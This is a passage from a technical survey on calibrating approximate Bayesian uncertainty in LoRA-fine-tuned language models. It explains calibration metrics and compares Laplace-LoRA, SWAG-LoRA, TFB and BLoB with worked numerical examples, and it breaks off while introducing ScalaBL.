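# Calibration of approximate Bayesian uncertainty in fine-tuned language models

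## From a single fine-tuned model to a distribution over its weights

A large language model is a neural network with billions of numerical weights. Given a text, it returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large general corpus, then often fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a much smaller dataset for one task, such as a few thousand multiple-choice questions with their answers. Fine-tuning normally produces a single value for each weight, but many other values could fit a small dataset, and the model could answer new questions differently with those values.

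Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over the model's weights instead of choosing a single setting, and average the model's predictions over that distribution. They use disagreement among the predictions from different weights to measure the uncertainty that remains given the data. A user might then have the model decline to answer when the disagreement is large. Computing the exact distribution is infeasible for a language model, so practical methods use an approximation, which may be too narrow or too wide.

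### Low-rank adapters

Most of this research concerns one economical form of fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the pretrained weights alone and training a small correction to them, the low-rank adapter. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into W₀x. With an adapter the output becomes

h = W₀x + BAx,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes A and B only. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero and the model begins exactly where pretraining left it. Hu and colleagues also multiply BAx by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes.

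With d = k = 4096, W₀ has 16,777,216 entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with rank-8 adapters, which left about 6 million weights to train. A full covariance matrix for 6 million weights would still have 36 trillion entries, so their method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Gaussian with a restricted covariance around the trained adapter weights.

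### Scoring stated probabilities

For a question with a fixed list of answers, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when its confidence equals how often it is right, so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 are correct. Three scores relate to this property, called predictive calibration, and lower is better for each.

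Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over questions. If the correct answers to two yes/no questions get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the NLL is (0.105 + 1.609) / 2 = 0.857. One confident mistake can dominate the average, since a correct answer with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9. Expected NLL is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

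The Brier score is the average squared distance between the model's list of probabilities and a list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The same two questions contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, which average to a score of 0.65. Some authors count only one of the two answers to a yes/no question, which halves the score, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

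Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model makes five predictions with confidence 0.9, three of them right, and five with confidence 0.6, four of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.25. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't show this because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

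Another weakness of ECE is that a model with chance accuracy can score well if its confidence is equally low. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian adapters. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 160 examples from Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two candidate answers. BLoB, a method that learns a Gaussian distribution over A during fine-tuning, reached an excellent ECE of 0.020 with an accuracy of 50.2%, which is chance. Its NLL of 0.694 revealed the problem, since always assigning 50% to each answer scores 0.693. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy and NLL alongside ECE.

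### Why a single fit tends to be overconfident

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the adapter that makes the training answers most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE). A common variant adds a penalty on large weights. Both give a point estimate, meaning a single fitted adapter. Guo and colleagues described how such fitting can inflate confidence in image and text classifiers. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can lower the loss only by raising the network's confidence in them. In one of their image networks, test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the test set got worse.

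The effect in language models can be severe. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the small version of Winogrande, which has 640 training examples. The point estimate answered 67.4% of test questions correctly, with an ECE of 31.2%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was near 99%. Its NLL was 3.15, which is far worse than the score from assigning 50% to each answer.

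Calibration improves with more training data. On Winogrande, the point estimate of Samplawski and colleagues for Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.264 with 160 training examples, 0.227 with 640, 0.170 with 2,558 and 0.053 with 10,234. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of less repetition. Their standard training run is 5,000 steps of four examples each, or 125 passes over the smallest set and about two over the largest, and repetition by itself raises confidence.

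Overfitting of this kind is only part of the explanation. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. They assumed Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a logistic model, and let the number of weights d and the number of examples n grow in proportion. They proved that when d/n is small, the maximum-likelihood fit is still overconfident at every confidence level above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. When a linear rule can separate the training labels perfectly, no finite best fit exists, so training drives the weights towards infinity and the probabilities towards 0 and 1. An adapter with 6 million weights and 640 examples is far outside the theorem's range and looks more like the separable case, but the proof does not apply to a transformer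 because it is not a linear model. Bai and colleagues also constructed a classifier that is underconfident at some levels, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

Results in practice are also mixed. Fine-tuning often makes models overconfident, but the effect depends on the task and on when training stops. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and ECE by 13.1%. By contrast, *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model to predict users' next "like" improved both its accuracy and its calibration, lowering ECE to 0.0056. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models over ten epochs (full passes through the data) and found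 that the quality of their confidence scores could change considerably from one epoch to the next.

### Prior, posterior and the averaged prediction

A Bayesian treatment begins with the same adapter and asks how plausible each possible setting of it is. Write θ for all the entries of A and B together, and D for the fine-tuning data. The prior p(θ) expresses what one assumes about θ before seeing D. Yang and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance for every entry. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that the model with adapter θ assigns to the training answers. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

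p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ).

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the weight setting at the peak of the posterior. With a Gaussian prior, finding it is equivalent to maximizing the log-likelihood with a penalty on squared weights. A point estimate gives the peak's location but not its width.

The prior's variance controls how far fine-tuning can move the model. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, centre their prior on the pretrained weights. They note that a very small variance leaves the fine-tuning data with little influence, while a very large one loses the benefit of pretraining. They choose a value in between using the likelihood on validation data.

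To predict the answer y to a new question x, one averages over all adapters in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral for a language model. In practice one replaces the posterior with a tractable approximate posterior q(θ), usually a Gaussian, draws N adapters from it, and averages their predicted probabilities:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, θₙ), with each θₙ drawn from q.

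Model averaging means averaging the model's predictions over several draws of its weights. Samplawski and colleagues use ten draws, which for most methods requires running the whole model ten times per question. The average of ten draws is still somewhat noisy. If the probability of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, the average has a standard error of about 0.06.

Averaging leaves confidence unchanged where the adapters give the same answer with similar confidence and lowers it where they give different answers, so it can reduce overconfidence selectively. But if q is so narrow that every draw is close to the point estimate, averaging reproduces the point estimate's predictions and takes ten times the compute.

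### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 60% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Balabanov and Linander illustrate the first with the prompt "The color of the sky is", which has several reasonable continuations. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data, and more training would not single out one answer. Their contrasting prompt is "Large language models are", given to a model whose training text predates the idea. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the weights have not had the chance to learn, and more data would reduce it. The line between the two depends on the model. Balabanov and Linander count the square root of 123456789 as aleatoric for current language models because a given architecture may be unable to compute it however long it trains, even though the answer is definite.

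We can quantify the distinction with the entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers. With natural logarithms, the entropy for a yes/no question runs from 0, when one answer has probability 1, to 0.693, when both are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the predictions from individual weight draws leaves the mutual information between the answer and the weights, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average reduction in the posterior's entropy from learning the answer.

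Suppose three adapters drawn from a posterior answer a yes/no question, with an average probability of 0.60 for "yes".

| Probability of "yes" in the three draws | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of the draws | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.672 | 0.001 |
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.478 | 0.195 |

In the first row, all the adapters give "yes" a probability close to 0.5, and almost all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. In the second, one adapter gives "yes" a probability close to 1 and another puts it below 0.5, so 29% of the total entropy comes from uncertainty about the weights. The predictive variance, which is the variance of the predicted probability across draws, is also higher in the second row (0.082) than in the first (0.0003). A point estimate is equivalent to a single draw, so its predictive variance and the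 share of its entropy due to uncertainty about the weights are always zero.

The scores for stated probabilities (NLL, the Brier score and ECE) depend only on the averaged prediction. That prediction is 0.60 in both rows of the example, so the scores are the same whichever row is right. A method can therefore do well on all three while its split between the two kinds of uncertainty is wrong.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

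Papers on Bayesian fine-tuning use "calibration" for two properties that are easily confused, though neither guarantees the other. The first is fidelity to the posterior, which is whether the approximate distribution q matches the exact posterior p(θ | D) under the chosen prior and likelihood. The second is predictive calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

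A poor approximation to a posterior can predict better than the exact posterior does. Suppose that the correct answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time, that this frequency is the only unknown, and that the training data contain ten such questions, nine with the answer "yes". Suppose also that an analyst's strong prior is centered on one half and carries the weight of 50 earlier "yes" answers and 50 "no" answers. The exact posterior then predicts "yes" with probability (50 + 9) / (100 + 10) = 0.54, which is 36 percentage points too low, and puts about 95% of its mass between 0.44 and 0.63. The maximum-likelihood estimate puts all its mass on 0.90, so it approximates this posterior very poorly but predicts "yes" with the correct probability.

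A wrong likelihood has the same effect. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, generated 100 data points around a straight line with slope 1, with noise that grew along the line, then fitted a model that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. They then took a Gaussian approximation that matched this posterior almost perfectly and widened it. The wider they made it, the better it scored on new data. The best-scoring version had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, about five times as wide as the exact one, and an analyst using it could not have concluded that the slope differed from zero. The excess spread in the weights had made up for noise that the model left out. Deshpande and colleagues found the same pattern with SWAG, an off-the-shelf method that fits a Gaussian to the weights an optimiser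 visits late in training, and also in examples with little or no error in the model.

The exact posterior gives calibrated predictions if the true weights are a draw from the prior and the likelihood is right. A probability computed from it is then the actual conditional probability of the outcome, and over many such draws the stated probabilities match the frequencies. But a zero-centred Gaussian prior over the entries of A and B is a convenience, and few would defend it as a description of how good adapters are distributed. Even a perfect approximation to an adapter's posterior would therefore need a separate test of its predictions.

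Calibrated predictions are not enough for a user who also needs mutual information, which measures the uncertainty that more data could remove. Temperature scaling, which divides a fitted model's raw output scores by one number chosen on validation data, targets predictive calibration directly and involves no posterior. Mutual information is defined only relative to a posterior, and an approximation that is too wide or too narrow distorts it. An approximation is underdispersed if it has less spread than the exact posterior and overdispersed if it has more, but both terms are ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the spread is in the weights or the predictions. Deshpande and colleagues' best-scoring approximation was badly overdispersed in the weights, while the exact posterior, which has the right spread in the weights by definition, gave predictions too narrow for the data.

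## Gaussian posteriors fitted after fine-tuning

The simplest way to get a distribution over adapters is to fine-tune as usual and fit a Gaussian around the result. The fine-tuning run gives the centre, so the main remaining choice is the width. Laplace-LoRA computes the width from the curvature of the log posterior at the trained adapter. SWAG-LoRA estimates it from how far the weights move late in training. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) increases the noise added to the adapter until the model's performance changes by a set amount.

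### Laplace-LoRA: a Gaussian from curvature

Yang and colleagues first fine-tune an adapter in the usual way, which gives weights θ̂. They then approximate the log posterior around θ̂ with a second-order Taylor expansion:

log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ̂ | D) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ̂. If the curvature is high in some direction, the posterior probability drops quickly as the weights move that way. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, so the expansion approximates the posterior as a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, known as the Laplace approximation.

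The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a peak, but in practice θ̂ is only near a peak. Yang and colleagues set weight decay, which would represent the prior, to zero during fine-tuning and took the adapter after a limited number of steps. The adapter they label MAP is therefore an approximate maximum-likelihood fit, and the prior enters only when they compute the Gaussian's width.

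That prior gives every weight a variance of 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision, and it adds λ to each diagonal entry of H. The rest of H comes from the likelihood. In a neural network this part can have negative curvature in some directions, and then H⁻¹ may not be a valid covariance. Yang and colleagues replace it with the Fisher matrix, whose curvature is never negative:

F = Σₙ E[uₙuₙᵀ], where uₙ = ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ̂).

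The gradient is with respect to the adapter weights, and the expectation runs over answers y drawn from the model's own predictions for training question xₙ, whatever the correct answer is. The covariance of the approximate posterior is then

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.

This width depends partly on the model's confidence on its training questions. For a question with two possible answers, the contribution to F is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Further training that only pushes p towards 1 therefore tends to shrink F and widen the Gaussian, so the width also depends on when training stops.

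### Making the curvature small enough to store

A full Fisher matrix for 6 million weights is impractical to compute, so Yang and colleagues simplify it in two steps. First, they treat each A and each B as a separate linear layer and ignore all correlations between layers, including those between the A and B of the same adapter.

Within a layer, the gradient for the weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input a and the gradient g at the layer's output. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is a sum of terms (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) replaces the average of these products with the product of the averages:

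F_layer ≈ N × E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ].

Here N is the number of observations. The replacement is exact if aaᵀ and ggᵀ are uncorrelated across observations, and an approximation otherwise. For a rank-8 matrix A with 4,096 columns, it reduces a 32,768 × 32,768 block to a 4,096 × 4,096 factor and an 8 × 8 factor.

The larger factor still has as many entries as the frozen weight matrix, which would cancel the memory savings of using an adapter. Yang and colleagues therefore compress it to its leading directions, ten in the setting they describe. They append each new vector from the data to a running estimate, compute a singular value decomposition and keep only the top ten directions, so they never have to hold the full matrix in memory.

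The compression also widens the Gaussian, and keeping fewer directions widens it more. In the example above, 8 × 10 = 80 directions have a variance that reflects the data. The other 32,688 keep the full prior variance 1/λ, even where the discarded curvature would have reduced it. Keeping only the diagonal of F would take less computation, but Yang and colleagues found that this did not reliably improve calibration.

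### From weight variance to predictions

To predict, Yang and colleagues also simplify the network. A logit is the raw score for an answer, which the softmax function turns into a probability by exponentiating all the scores and dividing by their sum. Near θ̂ they treat the logits f as linear in the weights:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ̂(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂).

The matrix J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each adapter weight. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the logits have mean f_θ̂(x) and covariance

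Λ = J Σ Jᵀ.

For a four-choice question, Λ is a 4 × 4 matrix, however many weights the adapter has. The prediction is the average of the softmax probabilities over logits sampled from the four-dimensional Gaussian with covariance Λ.

Suppose a model has two weights, with F = diag(99, 0) and λ = 1. Then F + λI = diag(100, 1), so the weights have posterior variances of 0.01 and 1. A yes/no question whose single logit depends only on the first weight, with J = (1, 0), has a logit variance of 0.01. One that depends only on the second, with J = (0, 1), has a logit variance of 1. If the fitted logit is 2 for both questions, the point estimate gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 in each case. Averaging over the posterior leaves the first probability at 0.88 and lowers the second to 0.84.

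The training data determine most of the first weight's variance, while the second's comes entirely from the prior. With λ = 0.1, the first variance stays at about 0.01 and the second rises to 10, which lowers the averaged probability for the second question to 0.71. Most directions in a real adapter resemble the second weight. Each two-choice training question adds at most one direction to the exact Fisher matrix, so 640 questions constrain at most 640 of the 6 million directions. The prior precision, which Yang and colleagues tune on either the training data or a validation set, therefore strongly affects the averaged probability for any question that depends on the other directions.

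The logit variance also depends on which layers the posterior covers. When Yang and colleagues tuned λ on the training data, almost all the variance came from layers below the last one, and a version restricted to the output layer's adapter had far less. Tuning λ on validation questions instead greatly increased the restricted version's variance. That version then predicted reasonably well, but they note that its posterior differed dramatically from what they would expect under Bayesian inference.

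*Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) contains a real case of zero curvature. Jiang and Park study models that fill in masked tokens in any order, and they fit a Laplace-style covariance around untrained adapters, whose B matrices are still zero. Changing A then has no effect on the output, so the Fisher block for A is exactly zero and A keeps its prior variance. A linearised prediction would leave out that variance because the derivatives with respect to A are also zero. Jiang and Park instead sample both matrices and run the model with their product, so the prior variance of A does affect the predictions.

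Yang and colleagues linearised the network because earlier work had commonly found this more effective than running the network with sampled weights. A likely reason is that a sampled adapter differs from θ̂ by a full prior draw in very many directions, which can take it well outside the region where the quadratic expansion holds.

They also found it better to sample the logits jointly. Suppose two logits each have a variance of 4 and always change by the same amount. The softmax depends only on their difference, which stays fixed, but sampling them separately would give that difference a variance of 8. In their comparison, joint sampling consistently had the highest accuracy and was among the best on NLL, while three shortcuts that ignore the covariance between logits sometimes did worse.

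### SWAG-LoRA: a Gaussian from the training path

*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called SWAG, which does not require computing curvature. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using the gradient from a small random batch of examples. If the learning rate, which scales each step, stays constant, the weights keep moving around a good fit instead of settling on it. SWAG treats these successive weights as if they were draws from the posterior.

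Onal and colleagues hold the learning rate at half the maximum used in fine-tuning and record the adapter weights at intervals, typically once per epoch. The mean of the Gaussian is the average of the T recorded points, w̄ = (1/T) Σᵢ wᵢ. The covariance combines two estimates:

Σ = ½ (Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank).

The diagonal matrix Σ_diag contains the variance of each weight over all T points. The other term is Σ_low-rank = D̂D̂ᵀ / (K − 1), where the columns of D̂ are the deviations of the last K points from the running average. Both terms estimate the variance of each weight, so the factor of one half keeps the variances at roughly their observed size, but it halves the covariances between weights.

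Whether this spread resembles the posterior's depends on the optimiser's settings. Consider one weight and a quadratic loss, where h is the average curvature of the loss for one example and s² is the variance of the gradient between examples. Under plain SGD with learning rate η and batch size b, the weight ends up fluctuating with variance

ηs² / (bh(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηs² / (2bh).

With a flat prior and n training examples, the posterior variance is 1/(nh). Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the SGD variance and doubling the batch size halves it, but neither changes the posterior. Adding data narrows the posterior but doesn't change the SGD variance. With a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 4 and h = s² = 1, the SGD variance is 0.00126. The posterior variance is close to this for 640 examples, at 0.00156, but for 10,240 examples it is 0.0001, so the variance of SWAG's Gaussian is 13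 times too large. Adaptive optimisers follow a different formula, and Onal and colleagues chose a constant learning rate after trying many schedules, rather than deriving it from a posterior.

SWAG and Laplace-LoRA can also give opposite results. In the two-weight case, the second weight has no effect on the training questions, so its gradient is zero and SGD never moves it. SWAG therefore gives it a variance of 0, while Laplace-LoRA gives it a variance of 1. When a model becomes nearly certain of the correct answers to its training questions, the gradients almost vanish and SWAG's spread tends to shrink, while the Laplace Gaussian widens.

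The estimate also depends on how many points are recorded. The last K points can capture correlated movement in at most K directions, out of millions, and a variance estimated from a few points is noisy. Points recorded close together in training are similar, so they understate the spread. If the weights are still drifting steadily towards a better fit, the estimated variance includes that drift, even though it is unrelated to the posterior.

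Finally, the user can multiply the spread by a sampling scale. Onal and colleagues left it at 1.0 but point out that it trades calibration against accuracy, so in practice it is a parameter to tune. They also tested MultiSWAG, which pools the Gaussians from five training runs, so its spread includes the differences between runs.

### TFB: the largest tolerable noise

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to A in a finished adapter. They use one noise scale σ for all layers, so choosing the covariance only requires choosing σ.

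If every entry of A received the same amount of noise, the effect would depend on how the adapter is scaled. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged, but noise of a fixed size in A would then move the output ten times as far. TFB avoids this by first computing the singular value decomposition B = U diag(s) Vᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and s contains r positive numbers. It then replaces B with B′ = U diag(s) and A with A′ = VᵀA, which have the same product, and adds noise with standard deviation σ/sᵢ to each entry in row i of A′. Multiplication by B′ cancels the sᵢ, so the noise in the full weight matrix has standard deviation σ in every direction spanned by the columns of B and zero in all directions perpendicular to them. Two adapters with the same product BA and the same σ therefore get the same distribution.

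Shi and colleagues then set σ by binary search. They take 500 training questions as an anchor set and label them with the adapter's noise-free answers. Starting from a range of 0.001 to 0.015, they measure the NLL on the anchor set at the midpoint. If the NLL has changed by less than 0.3%, they continue in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. They stop after five rounds. At test time they average over ten draws.

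### Is TFB's noise scale a posterior width?

Shi and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that links it to variational inference, which picks the member of a family of distributions that minimises

average NLL + κ × KL(q ‖ prior).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the approximate posterior q is from the prior. With κ = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, the variational problem is ordinary variational inference, and other values give a generalised version. The theorem assumes that the NLL is convex in σ over the relevant range, and that the prior is centred on the trained adapter and wider than any σ in that range. Under these conditions KL falls as σ grows, so minimising it subject to a limit on the NLL means choosing the largest σ that the limit allows. For every κ, some tolerance therefore gives the same σ as the variational problem.

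The proof is sound, but it doesn't identify which tolerance corresponds to κ = 1/n, and Shi and colleagues use 0.3% for every dataset. If the prior is much wider than σ, that tolerance implies a κ far below 1/n. For small noise, the increase in NLL is proportional to σ², so at the chosen σ, a 1% increase in σ raises the NLL by at most 0.006% of its noise-free value. On two-choice questions that value is at most 0.693, because the adapter's own top answer has a probability of at least one half. The same 1% increase in σ lowers the KL by 0.01 for each noisy weight. For a single rank-8 matrix with 4,096 columns, setting the NLL increase equal to κ times the KL decrease gives a κ of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. With 640 training examples, 1/n is 0.0016, which is more than 10,000 times as large, and counting the other adapted matrices widens the gap. The chosen σ would solve the ordinary variational problem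 only if the prior were almost exactly as narrow as σ, but Shi and colleagues suggest a prior standard deviation of 1, while their chosen σ is about 0.004.

The centre of the prior is another difficulty, because the theorem places it on an adapter that the data have already shaped.

Shi and colleagues' noise scales also look unlike posterior widths. For adapters trained by maximum likelihood, σ averaged 0.00450 on the small Winogrande set (640 training examples) and 0.00435 on the medium one (2,258). With 3.5 times as much data, the posterior standard deviation of a weight that the data determine well would fall by almost half, but σ fell by 3%, which is less than the resolution of the search. σ stayed between 0.0038 and 0.0045 across all six datasets, the largest of which has 9,427 examples. This evidence is weaker than the calculation of κ, because a posterior dominated by its prior would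 also keep its width as the data grew.

σ is therefore set by a tuning rule, not estimated as the width of the posterior. By default, it is the largest amount of noise that can be added to the adapter before its agreement with its own earlier answers changes by 0.3%. The search does not use the correct answers. Shi and colleagues treat the tolerance as adjustable and suggest a larger one for overfitted adapters. The rule may still produce well-calibrated predictions, but the tolerance also sets the scale of any mutual information computed from the draws.

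### Memory and run time

Each method saves effort at a different stage. The table lists the overhead that Yang et al. and Shi et al. measured, along with the overhead that follows from SWAG-LoRA's design.

| Method | Work to fit the Gaussian | Extra storage | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Gradients over the training set; 2–14% more time and 1–4% more memory than fine-tuning, with ten fits in one run | Compressed Kronecker factors | One forward pass, plus derivatives of each answer's logit |
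| SWAG-LoRA | A stretch of training at a constant learning rate | About K + 2 copies of the adapter | 15 forward passes |
| TFB | Up to five noisy evaluations of 500 questions, without gradients | r standard deviations per adapted matrix | 10 forward passes |

Yang and colleagues estimate that a single Laplace fit at the end of training would add only about 1% to the run time. Prediction is more demanding. Samplawski and colleagues found that, on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew far faster with model size than that of any other method. It was also slower than a point estimate, although it needs no repeated forward passes. The probable cause is the derivatives in J, which require backpropagation through the network for every test question. Methods that sample whole adapters can run the draws one after another, so their peak memory is about the same as for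 a single adapter.

SWAG-LoRA needs comparatively little storage. With K = 10 and 6 million adapter weights, it stores 72 million numbers, or about 0.3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

TFB's search takes about the same time whatever the size of the training set. With batches of four questions, it took 1,203 seconds on the small Winogrande set and 1,452 seconds on BoolQ, a larger set of yes/no questions. Fine-tuning took 338 and 6,489 seconds respectively. The search used 55–80% of the memory that fine-tuning needed. On a combined test set of 7,173 questions, ten draws took 1,114 seconds, against 118 for the point estimate. Adding noise only to the last layer cut this to 182 seconds, because the earlier layers need to run only once. Shi and colleagues kept the σ from the full search for this version, although noise in a single layer would presumably have met the same tolerance at a larger σ.

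## Posteriors learned during fine-tuning or approximated by repeated sampling

The methods in the previous section fine-tune an adapter first and estimate the Gaussian's width afterwards. Variational methods fit the centre and the width together, so noise in the weights also affects the centre. Ensembles, dropout and Langevin sampling produce several versions of the adapter and average their predictions, without fitting a Gaussian.

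### The variational objective

Variational inference searches a family of tractable distributions for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)), the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) over adapters drawn from q. Nobody can compute p(θ | D) for a language model, but by Bayes' rule its logarithm is log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D). Substituting this gives

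KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) = log p(D) − ELBO(q), where

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)).

The term log p(D) is the same for every q, so maximising the ELBO (evidence lower bound) brings q as close to the posterior as the family allows. The expected log-likelihood is high when adapters drawn from q fit the training answers, and the KL term penalises moving q away from the prior. Negating the ELBO and dividing by n gives the form that appeared in the analysis of TFB, average NLL + κ × KL, with κ = 1/n.

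Training requires the gradient of an average over q with respect to q's own parameters. If q is a Gaussian with independent weights, each weight can be written as θ = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. Because the distribution of ε doesn't depend on μ or σ, backpropagation works as usual. Each step draws ε, runs the model with the perturbed adapter on a small batch, and computes the gradient g of the loss at the perturbed weight. The gradient of the loss is then g with respect to μ and gε with respect to σ. The step then adds the gradient of the KL term, which has a closed form for Gaussians, and updates μ and σ.

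Where the loss curves upwards, g tends to be larger when ε is positive than when it is negative. The product gε is then positive on average, and the update makes σ smaller. The KL term has the opposite effect, because a very narrow Gaussian is far from a wide prior. With prior variance σₚ² and n training examples whose loss has average curvature h, the two effects balance at

σ² = 1 / (nh + 1/σₚ²).

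This is the variance that a Laplace approximation would give the weight if it ignored the other weights, except that h is the curvature averaged over draws from q instead of the curvature at one point.

### A weight on the KL term

Implementations often multiply the KL term by a weight β. The balance then becomes

σ² = 1 / (nh/β + 1/σₚ²),

so a β below 1 has the same effect as including every training example 1/β times. Suppose nh = 100 and the prior variance is 1. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the variance from 0.0099 to 0.0010, which makes the standard deviation less than a third as large. A weight with no curvature keeps its prior variance of 1 at either setting. The result is a form of cold posterior in which only the likelihood is sharper, and its centre also moves towards the maximum-likelihood fit.

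Researchers usually set β low because an adapter has far more weights than there are training examples. For a weight centred on zero, shrinking σ to a tenth of the prior's standard deviation adds 1.81 to the KL term. Shrinking it for all 32,768 entries of one rank-8 matrix A with 4,096 columns adds about 59,000. Guessing on 640 two-choice questions gives a total NLL of only 444, so at β = 1 no improvement over guessing could offset that increase. Most of the Gaussians would therefore stay close to the prior.

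### Independent Gaussians over A in BLoB

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives each entry of A its own mean Mᵢⱼ and standard deviation Ωᵢⱼ. B has no distribution, but training still updates it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and rank 8, A contains 32,768 random weights.

Wang and colleagues keep B fixed within each draw because it starts at zero. If B were random, its noise would pass through A and disturb the pretrained model from the first step. The disturbance would average out, but they argue that accurate estimates would need an impractical number of draws. With B at exactly zero, noise in A initially has no effect on the output, and it matters only as B grows. Keeping B fixed also halves the memory needed for the standard deviations. However, BLoB approximates the distribution of A given one fitted B, so it leaves out uncertainty about B.

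Independent entries of A do not make the entries of the full weight matrix independent. Column j of BA has covariance

B diag(Ω₁ⱼ², …, Ωᵣⱼ²) Bᵀ,

so entries in the same column are correlated through B, while different columns are independent. The noise lies entirely in the directions that the columns of B span. When the posterior correlates the entries of A strongly, assuming independence also tends to make q too narrow.

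The standard deviations Ω start close to zero, and training has to enlarge them. Wang and colleagues speed this up by writing Ω = G² and training G. At Ω = 0.0025, G is 0.05 and the −log Ω part of the KL term has a gradient of −40 with respect to G. With a common alternative, Ω = log(1 + exp(ρ)), the gradient with respect to ρ is about −1 at the same Ω. If training stops before the standard deviations settle, they still partly reflect their starting values.

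Another technique, flipout, reduces the variance of the gradients. Normally all the questions in a batch share one draw of A. Flipout multiplies the rows and columns of the noise matrix by random signs, chosen separately for each question. A Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric, so each flipped matrix is still a valid draw, and every question gets different noise for little extra computation.

BLoB also re-weights the KL term during training. In *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe its schedule as needing careful tuning. Wang and colleagues report that the prior's standard deviation controls a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The final widths therefore depend on several choices as well as the data.

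### One random scale per component in ScalaBL

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, place a vector s of r numbers between the two adapter matrices:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A.

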